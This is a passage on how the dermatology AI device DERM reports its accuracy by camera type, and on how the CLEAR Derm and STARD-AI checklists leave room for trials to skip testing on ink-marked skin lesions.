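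DERM's manufacturer already reports results separately for different cameras. In one trial, the AUC for squamous cell carcinoma among biopsied lesions was 0.889 with an iPhone 6S and 0.849 with a Samsung phone. The manufacturer could easily separate results by ink too if the trial included enough marked lesions.

Reporting checklists encourage this kind of openness but do not require an ink test. Under CLEAR Derm, which a working group of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration published in 2022, researchers should describe the artefacts in their images. STARD-AI, a 2025 checklist for diagnostic studies of AI in any branch of medicine, has a more general request for details of how they selected and prepared their data. A team could satisfy both by stating that it had excluded every marked picture. Readers would then know that the trial had not tested the device on marked pictures, but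 not how the device handles them.
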